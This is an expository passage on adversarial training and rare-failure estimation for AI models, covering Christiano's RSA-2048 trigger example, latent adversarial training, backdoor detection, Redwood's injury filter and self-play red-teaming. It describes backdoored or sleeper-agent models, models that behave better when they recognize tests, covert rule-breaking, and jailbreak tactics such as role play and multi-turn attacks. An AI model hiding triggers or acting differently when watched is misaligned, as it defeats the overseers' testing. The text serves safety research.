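The largest number factored in the challenge series had 829 bits until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored one with 862 bits. Later that month, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, the 896-bit calculation took ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 30 GPU-years. Both Lu and Weis used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, adapted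 to run on GPUs.

The website also estimates how much more work the remaining numbers would take with the same algorithm:

| Number | Bits | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-280 | 928 | 2.4 times |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | 30 times |
| RSA-1536 | 1,536 | 3 million times |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | 35 billion times |

At that rate, RSA-2048 would need about a trillion GPU-years, or 500 million years on 2,048 processors. The estimate ignores memory limits and other practical constraints, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

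A better algorithm could change this suddenly. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected systems. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin inferred that AI has made no progress on factoring, because the US National Security Agency still accepts RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had a briefing on the discovery, was more cautious. He told people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

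If someone published the factors of RSA-2048, developers could put them in a training prompt and remove Christiano's flaw. But that wouldn't fix a model that fails only when given the factors of a 4,096-bit number, or any other input that is easy to recognize and hard to produce.

Hubinger also considered a model that fails only when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. This is worse in one respect, because in 2019 nobody could show that such a proof existed. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, so an adversary can at least prove that a failing input exists. AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A developer could now use that proof as a training input, but a model released a year earlier could already have encountered it.

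### Training on a description of the input

Christiano's answer is relaxed adversarial training, which lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing an actual input. He called such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would probably behave badly in that situation, and training penalizes it if so.

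Hubinger quotes two requirements that Christiano set for these descriptions. The adversary must be able to easily find a description that exposes the model if one exists, and a good model must be able to pass on all of them. These requirements conflict if the adversary can describe anything. No model can pass on "the inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because the description already assumes that the model fails.

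Hubinger's version allows very general descriptions but weights each one by how likely it is to come true. Let $x$ be an input the model $M$ will receive after release, and let $\alpha$ be the adversary's description. The penalty is

$$P(x \text{ fits } \alpha)\;\times\;P(M \text{ behaves unacceptably on } x \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha).$$

In each round of training, the adversary examines the model and proposes a description of a set of inputs. The overseer estimates how likely an input matching the description is to occur, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on such an input. The training algorithm multiplies the two estimates and adjusts the model to reduce the product.

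Suppose the overseer estimates a 1% chance that the model will ever meet the factors, and a 90% chance that it would misbehave if it did. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.009. If training removes the check for the factors and the estimated chance of misbehavior falls to one in a million, the penalty falls to 0.00000001. Training can therefore reward removing the flaw even though the overseer has never seen the factors.

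If both estimates are right, the penalty is the probability of a failure that fits the description. It can't exceed the model's total probability of failure, and it equals that total when the description covers every failure. An adversary could always reach this maximum by proposing "an input on which the model misbehaves". The probability of failure given that description would be 1, but the overseer would still have to estimate the probability that such an input occurs, which is as hard as the original problem. Hubinger acknowledges that a good description only moves the work from the overseer to the adversary.

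"Unacceptable" here refers only to the kinds of behaviour that the model must never show. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. This makes the judgment condition easier to meet, because the judge has to recognize only unacceptable behaviour and doesn't need to identify the best answer to every input.

### What the penalty asks of interpretability

The overseer can't run the model on the real input, so it has to predict the model's behavior from its internal structure. Interpretability researchers try to make this possible by explaining what the parts of a network do.

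Hubinger proposed that the overseer be an amplified version of the model, for example one with more time to think, tools for inspecting networks, and people to help it. He concluded that this overseer must have more information about the model than the model has about itself. Otherwise, the model could act on a trigger that the overseer had missed.

An overseer that can't understand the model should remain uncertain and penalize it. This stops bad models from passing because they are hard to read, but the overseer will also penalize good models that it can't understand. The method therefore works only if training can find a capable, well-behaved model that is transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its good behavior. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, because the overseer needs strong evidence to approve a model but only a plausible doubt to penalize it.

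A model that is already deceptive can't be trusted to oversee itself. Hubinger suggested having an earlier version, which developers still trust, inspect the later ones. If it found a problem, developers could search back for where the problem first appeared and retrain from just before it. This requires each version to inspect its successors well enough to catch them before they learn to deceive it.

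The penalty could also make matters worse by removing the flaws that the inspection tools reveal and leaving the ones they miss. Hubinger replies that the tools have to work only until training has ruled out deception, because until then the model isn't trying to fool them. The danger is then ordinary overfitting, in which training fits the model to accidental errors in the overseer's judgments. He thought researchers could solve that problem, but he hadn't shown that they could.

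In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, looks for ways to estimate how often a model will fail badly without having to find an input that makes it fail. A simple case shows why this might be possible. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a 256-bit hash of its input is all zeros. Nobody knows how to find such an input, but someone who understands the check can estimate that about one random input in $2^{256}$ will trigger the misbehavior.

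ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports the first tests of such estimates, on very small language models. The task was to estimate how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for sampling them more often than they would occur at random. The other, activation extrapolation, measures the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rarer cases. Both did better than counting random samples, but importance sampling did best. That is discouraging for the RSA-2048 problem, where only activation extrapolation could work, because importance sampling has to find inputs that nobody can find.

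### Changing the activity inside the network

Latent adversarial training is a practical relative of Christiano's idea that needs no overseer to read the model. The adversary takes an ordinary input and changes the numbers that the network computes partway through. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before this point and $g_\theta$ the part after it, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

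This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the change $\delta$ moved from the input to the inside of the network.

Suppose Christiano's model has an internal signal that is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 when the factors are present, and the model misbehaves when the signal exceeds 0.5. The adversary can't produce the factors, but it can add 0.6 to the signal on an ordinary input. The model then misbehaves, and training can weaken the link between the signal and the bad behaviour.

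The limit $\epsilon$ matters as much here as it does for images. An adversary that may add only 0.3 never triggers the failure, while one that may change the internal activity without limit can make any network, even a harmless one with no trigger, produce any output. A large change can also misrepresent what the network would do. A model may need to represent how a dishonest person would act, for instance to detect fraud, and a large enough change could make the model act that way itself.

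In principle, a network could also spread its check for the trigger over many layers in a scrambled form, so that no small change at any one layer would have the same effect as seeing the factors.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image classifiers and language models. It usually made them more robust to new kinds of attack than ordinary adversarial training did, and they performed better on ordinary data. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had the adversary push models towards specific bad behaviour instead of errors in general. This removed deliberately planted failures more effectively, even though the defenders did not use the triggers. It also made chatbots more robust than a leading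 form of adversarial training on prompts did, with orders of magnitude less computing.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests. After latent adversarial training, about 75% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests lay along just two directions. The training made the model more resistant to attacks that suppressed refusal using directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable to attacks using its own directions, which an adaptive attacker with access to its internals could carry out.

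Internal changes also don't cover everything that real prompts can do. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counted a defence as failing on a harmful request if any of several attacks worked. Earlier defences failed on more than half of the requests. Training on a mixture of real adversarial prompts and small changes to the prompts' numerical representations reduced this to under 20%. The training adversary therefore still had to find real prompts that made the model fail, which it can't do when the trigger is something like the factors of RSA-2048.

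### Detecting and removing hidden failures

A developer could instead leave the failure in the model and try to recognize the trigger when it arrives. This is easier than adversarial training in one respect, because the developer doesn't have to produce the input, only notice that something is wrong with it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker starts with a clean function and then receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same on almost all other inputs. The defender then receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

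One defence is to learn the function again. Suppose 10,000 examples are enough to learn it with 99% accuracy, and the altered version differs on one input in a million. The defender draws 10,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. There is at most a 1% chance that any of these labels is altered. If none is, the new function learns only from clean answers, so it gives the clean answer to the trigger 99% of the time. The defender raises an alarm if the two functions disagree. This catches at least 98% of triggers and gives false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

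With unlimited computing power, this kind of defence works as long as the VC dimension of the class is small compared with the number of inputs per altered answer, which is a million here. It would be hard to use on a chatbot because retraining a large model is expensive and two separately trained chatbots disagree on many harmless prompts.

Looking inside the function can take less work. A decision tree checks individual bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the clean and altered trees have 1,000 leaves each and differ on at most one in a trillion random inputs. The trigger reaches a leaf in the clean tree and a leaf with a different answer in the altered tree. The trees differ on every input that reaches both leaves, so at most one input in a trillion can do so. For inputs made of independent random bits, the share reaching both leaves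 is at least the product of their separate shares, so at least one of the leaves receives no more than one input in a million.

A decision tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of random inputs to leaves that each receive no more than one input in a million. The trigger is random relative to the clean tree, so the rare leaf it reaches is almost always in the altered tree. A defender who flags every input that reaches such a leaf catches at least 99.9% of triggers, with false alarms on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that decision trees can be easier to defend than to learn. This example is encouraging for interpretability because the defender uses the path an input takes through the tree as well as the tree's answer.

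However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell certain models with hidden failures from clean ones.

Assuming a random trigger is also generous. A trigger that a model developed during training need not be a typical input, and the factors of RSA-2048 are far from typical. But theorems about deliberate concealment may be too pessimistic about flaws that arise by accident, because training is not an attempt to hide them.

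For some tasks, developers can remove a hidden failure without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for several kinds of function, including linear ones. For example, suppose the right answer $f(x)$ is linear in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. Then $f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$ for any $r$. Suppose also that the model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. To find $f(x)$, the developer draws a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

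Even if $x$ is the trigger, the model almost never receives it. The method depends on the structure of the task and doesn't require knowing the model's parameters. Nobody knows a similar identity for tasks like writing an essay or running a company's computers, where the answer to one request can't be calculated from the answers to other, random requests.

### Models that recognize tests

Language models already use cues much simpler than a factoring puzzle to recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored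 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model may recognize a test when asked about it without behaving differently because of it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect on behavior by editing models' written reasoning and measuring covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning included remarks that the situation was a test of alignment, and more when the researchers removed such remarks.

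This makes the search condition harder to meet. An adversary may construct a situation in which a model would misbehave, and the model may still behave well because something about it looks artificial. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. But in adversarial training the adversary looks for unusual inputs, which may be the easiest to recognize as tests.

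### Whether training on caught misbehaviour carries over

When an adversary catches a model misbehaving, training can lower the loss by teaching the model either to stop misbehaving in general or to behave well only in situations like that one. Both give the same result on the training input. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) reports experiments in which conditional misbehaviour deliberately planted in language models survived adversarial training.

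Schoen and colleagues got a more encouraging but ambiguous result when they trained OpenAI's o3 to recall and apply principles against covert action before answering. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests unlike those used in training. But training also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested. Since these remarks reduce covert actions, some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

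The content of the training data seems to matter more than how closely it resembles the failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Claude that had misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical problems brought misbehaviour on the original test close to zero, even though the person, rather than the model, faced the dilemma in those examples. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

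Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on the correct answers to inputs it fails on can be the wrong approach, at least for behaviour that depends on the model's general character. Training on the reasons for good behaviour might also work in situations that no adversary can construct, because it doesn't require listing them. But the audits only covered situations that researchers could construct, so they don't show what a model would do if it saw a trigger like Christiano's.

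In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. His team studies the internals of models, which might reveal whether a model has good character or only behaves well in tests, before a situation arises in which the difference affects its behaviour.

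## A story writer that must never describe an injury

Christiano also proposed an experiment on failures that people can produce. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to build a story-writing program that would never describe an injury, whatever prompt it received. They chose injuries as a stand-in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause. No formula defines an injury, so people had to label the examples.

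The program had two parts. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the filter, then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury or make one worse. If the score was too high, the program discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. Adversarial training changed only the filter.

### Three rounds of attacks

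The first filter was trained on 166,210 labelled passages, about a tenth of which described an injury. Contractors then wrote stories to fool it, watching the score change as they edited. They could submit any story they thought described an injury if the filter scored it below 5%. They produced 1,492 examples, which GPT-3 paraphrased to make another 12,514.

For the last round, the researchers built a search tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. Contractors used the tool to rewrite passages that described injuries until the filter accepted them, which added 4,904 examples. Other people labelled the new examples, and the researchers retrained the filter after each round.

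Contractors could write both the prompt and the last sentence, even if the story model would never have produced that sentence. The researchers allowed this because a future AI system might deliberately try to get past its filter.

### Failure rate and attack effort

| | No filter | Filter before adversarial training | Filter after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries on ordinary prompts | 2.4% | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
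| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | – | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure, without it | – | 20 | 44 |
| Raters' preference over unfiltered text | 50% | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The first filter reduced injuries about 800-fold before any adversarial training, mostly because its cut-off was strict. It rejected every sentence that scored above about 0.2%, including a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected quality, because a story can continue in many ways. Raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss, though the researchers had chosen the cut-off to keep this figure near 49%. Ziegler and colleagues say that such a strict filter may not suit other writing tasks.

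Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but it did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary prompts. The final filter caught most of the stories that had fooled earlier versions. The stories that fooled the final filter usually fooled the earlier ones too, so training seems to have fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The failure rates in the table depend on very few cases. The test set of 100,033 ordinary passages contained 2,447 injuries, and each filter missed two or three of them. The 95% confidence interval for the final filter runs from zero to 0.0056%, and Ziegler and colleagues think even that is too narrow. The program generates sentences until the filter accepts one, so it usually answers even a prompt for which the filter accepts only one sentence in 50. A test with one sentence per prompt would include an accepted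 sentence for such a prompt only a fiftieth as often, so each failure among those sentences has to count 50 times. If the test missed just a few of these failures, the estimate would be much too low.

An attacker can find failures far more cheaply than someone checking random outputs. At a failure rate of 0.003%, the checker would have to read about 33,000 outputs to find one injury. The team estimated that this would cost about $10,000, compared with $8 for a contractor using the tool.

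In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Ziegler loosely matched the two measures to two strategies a deceptive model could use. It could wait for clear evidence that it had been deployed, the kind of unusual input that attackers look for. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it, though it would still happen in wide use.

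### The team's reassessment and its critics

Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the results fell well short of the goal and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave the story a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

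Ziegler suspected several causes. The contractors' instructions rewarded low scores rather than severe injuries, so most of their examples were borderline. In a typical example, a character only hints that somebody's throat was slit the day before. The researchers also updated the filter only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks. The filter may have learned to recognize the style of these attacks without getting better at recognizing injuries.

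The model was also small, with 304 million parameters, and did not even learn the examples it was given. With the cut-off raised to 50%, it still classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most of them described injuries.

The experiment therefore leaves at least three of the five conditions in doubt. The search missed blatant injuries, and the filter may have been too small to learn the task. Labellers also had trouble judging what counted as an injury. Early in the last round, they called only 40% of the contractors' submissions injurious and were unsure about another 30%. One of the final filter's two misses on ordinary text was a remark that a character "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk.

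Ziegler thought the team's own choices could explain the result, so he did not regard the project as proof that the method fails. He also thought the task was a poor model of the real danger. A filter can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the story, whereas the catastrophes that worried the team would take great skill to cause. He suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story model itself. Failing would then require the skill to describe an injury vividly, and the model could succeed by leaving such descriptions out.

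One critic of the first announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that no unassisted person could find a failure. He argued that a single doubling was far from this, and that the first doubling is probably the easiest. The researchers replied that they had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for such a small model. They expected larger models to learn more from each example. Other critics thought the outcome was predictable, since almost a decade of research had failed to defend image classifiers against much more limited attacks.

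In a comment on Ziegler's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a larger model, recognized the exploding eyes as violence when he asked it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the story had been written to fool a different model. How easily someone could fool GPT-3 with the same tools matters more.

### What a clean test record allows

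Suppose a model passes $N$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

This falls below 5% once $pN$ exceeds about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below $3/N$.

After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is 3,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. A billion uses a day is realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, at which a one-in-a-million failure would happen 2,500 times a day.

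The bound holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker's inputs do not. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model fail every time. A million random tests would almost certainly find nothing, and a billion ordinary uses a day would produce a failure about once every three years. But an attacker who finds one of these prompts can make the model fail on every attempt.

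The rarity of failing prompts is also a poor guide to how long an attacker will have to search, because that depends on whether there are clues to follow. In the injury experiment, contractors could see from the filter's score whether each edit had brought them closer to a failure, so they never had to guess at random.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

A prompt that produced a safe reply once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try, so a test that records only whether a model failed wastes information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It used the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest in a much larger one.

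Their method relies on a regularity in these extreme values. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then $-\log Q(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, even though none of the first 1,000 was likely to do so in a few thousand tries.

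Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, this figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts.

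The largest sets in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, and forecasting for billions of prompts would extend the trend much further. The method also assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the failure probability of a single prompt with fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000, so each appearance counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. If the reply appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is $50/10{,}000/500$, or one in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate. In the paper's tests, the method needed 10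 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly.

They also showed that testing one reply per request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

Even innocent rewording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply. When one request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about $5\times10^{-12}$ of giving a harmful reply. When another model rephrased the request to ask for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate rose to 0.15%. The first figure is too small to confirm by counting harmful replies directly, but the example shows why a low estimate for one prompt may not apply to similar prompts. The method also requires access to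 the model's internals and a judge that recognizes harmful replies.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead blended a small model with a version of it that no longer refuses. As the blend moved towards the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line. They extended this line to estimate the original model's compliance rate, which identified the prompts with rare failures using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct counting. The straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

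Liu and colleagues' method can estimate the rate of harmful replies without an unsafe version of the model. It starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it uses the model's internal activity to group replies that are about equally likely to become harmful. It then copies replies in the rare groups and drops some from the common ones. Each group keeps its total weight in the final count, so the estimate is right on average.

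Much rarer failures are still hard to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs that small language models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Methods that search for failing inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that extrapolates from internal activity avoided this but tended to overestimate. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable when checking for catastrophic risks, because an underestimate can lead people to miss a real failure.

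A reliable estimate could also improve training. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) describes training a model to minimize the estimated probability of bad behaviour as a generalization of adversarial training. This could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found. But the estimate is an average over a chosen distribution of inputs, so, like a clean test record, it is weak evidence of how the model will respond to prompts that an attacker chooses. An attacker can also change tactics in response to the model's replies, a case that Jones and colleagues left for later work.

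## Chatbots trained against attackers that learn alongside them

Redwood's contractors attacked a filter that changed only a few times, but a program can attack a model and retrain it far more often. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. They also proved that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt.

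### How Self-RedTeam works

Each round starts with a request from a dataset. Half of the requests are harmful, such as asking for a program that deletes government files, and half are benign, such as asking for a program that reads public government files. The model first plays the attacker and rewrites the request to draw out a harmful reply or, if the request is benign, a refusal. The same model then replies as the defender. In each role, it reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees this reasoning.

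The judge is a separate model, WildGuard. It labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns a reward for a harmless reply, plus another for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one. It loses the same amounts for doing the opposite, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward. Without the benign requests, the defender could win every round by refusing.

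Reinforcement learning then adjusts the shared parameters using the rewards from both roles. The attacker gets an extra reward if its rewriting keeps a harmful request harmful or a benign request benign. A full run takes two to four hours on four graphics processors.

### Why an equilibrium would be safe

The theorem is about a simplified game in which the attacker can send any prompt, the defender replies, and the judge scores the reply. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe replies score between 0 and 1. The defender's objective is to maximize the score, and the attacker's is to minimize it.

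When the attacker and defender are at an equilibrium, the defender gives no unsafe replies. If it gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score to −1. An attacker at equilibrium can't do better by switching, so the score would already have to be −1. But then the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, so the two would not be at an equilibrium.

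The argument covers every prompt the attacker could send, including those it never sends. By contrast, a defender that is optimal against one fixed attacker only has to be safe on the prompts that attacker uses. Prompts and replies have a maximum length, so the game is finite and the minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, though a given network may be unable to represent it.

The theorem can hold even if the chatbot is useless. Suppose refusing is the best possible reply to one prompt, such as a request for nerve gas instructions. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, they are at an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. The adversary that walled off the cheese had a similar effect, since it chose mazes from which the mouse could learn nothing.

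### What a near-equilibrium guarantees

Training can at best come close to an equilibrium. Suppose neither side can gain more than $e$ by switching strategies. Let $V$ be the average score when the two play each other, and let $R(p)$ be the defender's average score on a prompt $p$. The attacker could switch to sending only $p$, so $R(p)$ can't be more than $e$ below $V$. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores 0, so $V$ can't be below $-e$. Therefore, for every prompt,

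$$R(p)\;\ge\;V-e\;\ge\;-2e.$$

If $e$ is 0.01 and every safe reply scores 0, the defender gives an unsafe reply to any given prompt at most 2% of the time. That is still too often if an attacker can retry, because at that rate, sending the worst prompt 50 times would give a 64% chance of at least one unsafe reply. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would require an $e$ of $5\times10^{-10}$. Nobody can measure $e$ for a chatbot, because that would require computing an exact best response, as researchers can for limit poker.

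### How an average can hide unsafe replies

The guarantee is weaker if safe replies can score above 0, even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends the nerve gas request and the defender always refuses it, for a score of 0. On some other prompt, the defender gives a helpful answer worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time and an unsafe one worth −1 the rest of the time, so its average score is also 0. This is an equilibrium, because the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt the attacker never sends. After release, however, anyone who sends the second prompt has a one-in-three chance of getting an unsafe reply.

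Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only on average. They use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be the best possible on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender gives must then earn the top score available for that prompt, because otherwise the defender could raise its average on that prompt by always giving the best reply. The top score is at least 0, since refusing scores 0. In the example, the defender would have to give the helpful answer every time.

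This conclusion is stronger, but it relies on a much stronger assumption. The proof never uses the attacker's strategy. It assumes that the defender is optimal on every prompt and concludes that it is safe on every prompt, so the hard part is obtaining such a defender. MAGIC trains its defender only on prompts that its attacker produces.

The certainty also disappears if the defender is only close to optimal. If its average score on every prompt is within $e$ of the best available score $M$, the share of unsafe replies can be as high as $e/(1+M)$. For example, if $e$ is 0.01, up to 1% of replies can be unsafe on a prompt where refusing is best.

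### What rewarding helpfulness does to the proof

Both methods reward the defender for answering benign requests, and the proofs need refusing to remain an acceptable fallback. In MAGIC, harmlessness is worth 1 point and the right choice between answering and refusing is worth half a point:

| Original request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | 0.5 |
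| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 1.5 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0.5 |
| Benign | Harmful | −0.5 |

With these values, every safe reply earns a positive reward and every harmful one a negative reward, so the proof still works. If the developers tripled the half point to 1.5 to discourage refusals more strongly, refusing a benign request would earn −0.5 and giving a harmful reply to one would earn 0.5, so a positive reward would no longer mean that the reply was safe.

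Liu and colleagues also describe a version of their game in which the defender may not refuse benign requests. They say the theorem applies to it unchanged, but their proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which this version forbids. The proof can be repaired by having the defender instead refuse every harmful request and safely answer every benign one, but this assumes that some allowed defender can tell the two apart however the attacker words them. The existence condition holds trivially when safety is all that matters, because the defender can refuse everything, but it becomes a real assumption once the chatbot also has to be useful. The impossibility theorems for chatbots challenge assumptions of this kind.

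### What the training achieved

Self-RedTeam roughly halved the success rate of many attacks. On the chatbot Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset fell from 74% to 37%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a request based on the chatbot's replies, fell from 22% to 11%. The success rate of an attack spread over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%. The chatbot still answered 97% of benign requests worded to look harmful, compared with 99% before.

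Playing both roles also kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic of placing the request inside a detailed story. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This addresses a problem from Go, where an attacker that wins by exploiting one weakness is under little training pressure to find another. A drawback of sharing parameters is that the attacker sometimes refuses to write attacks, as it did roughly a quarter of the time with Llama-3.1-8B.

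MAGIC avoids this by using separate models. Its attacker first learns from examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, including role play, misspelling and translation. The two models then take turns, with one training for 15 steps while the other stays fixed. Wen and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
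|---|---|---|---|---|
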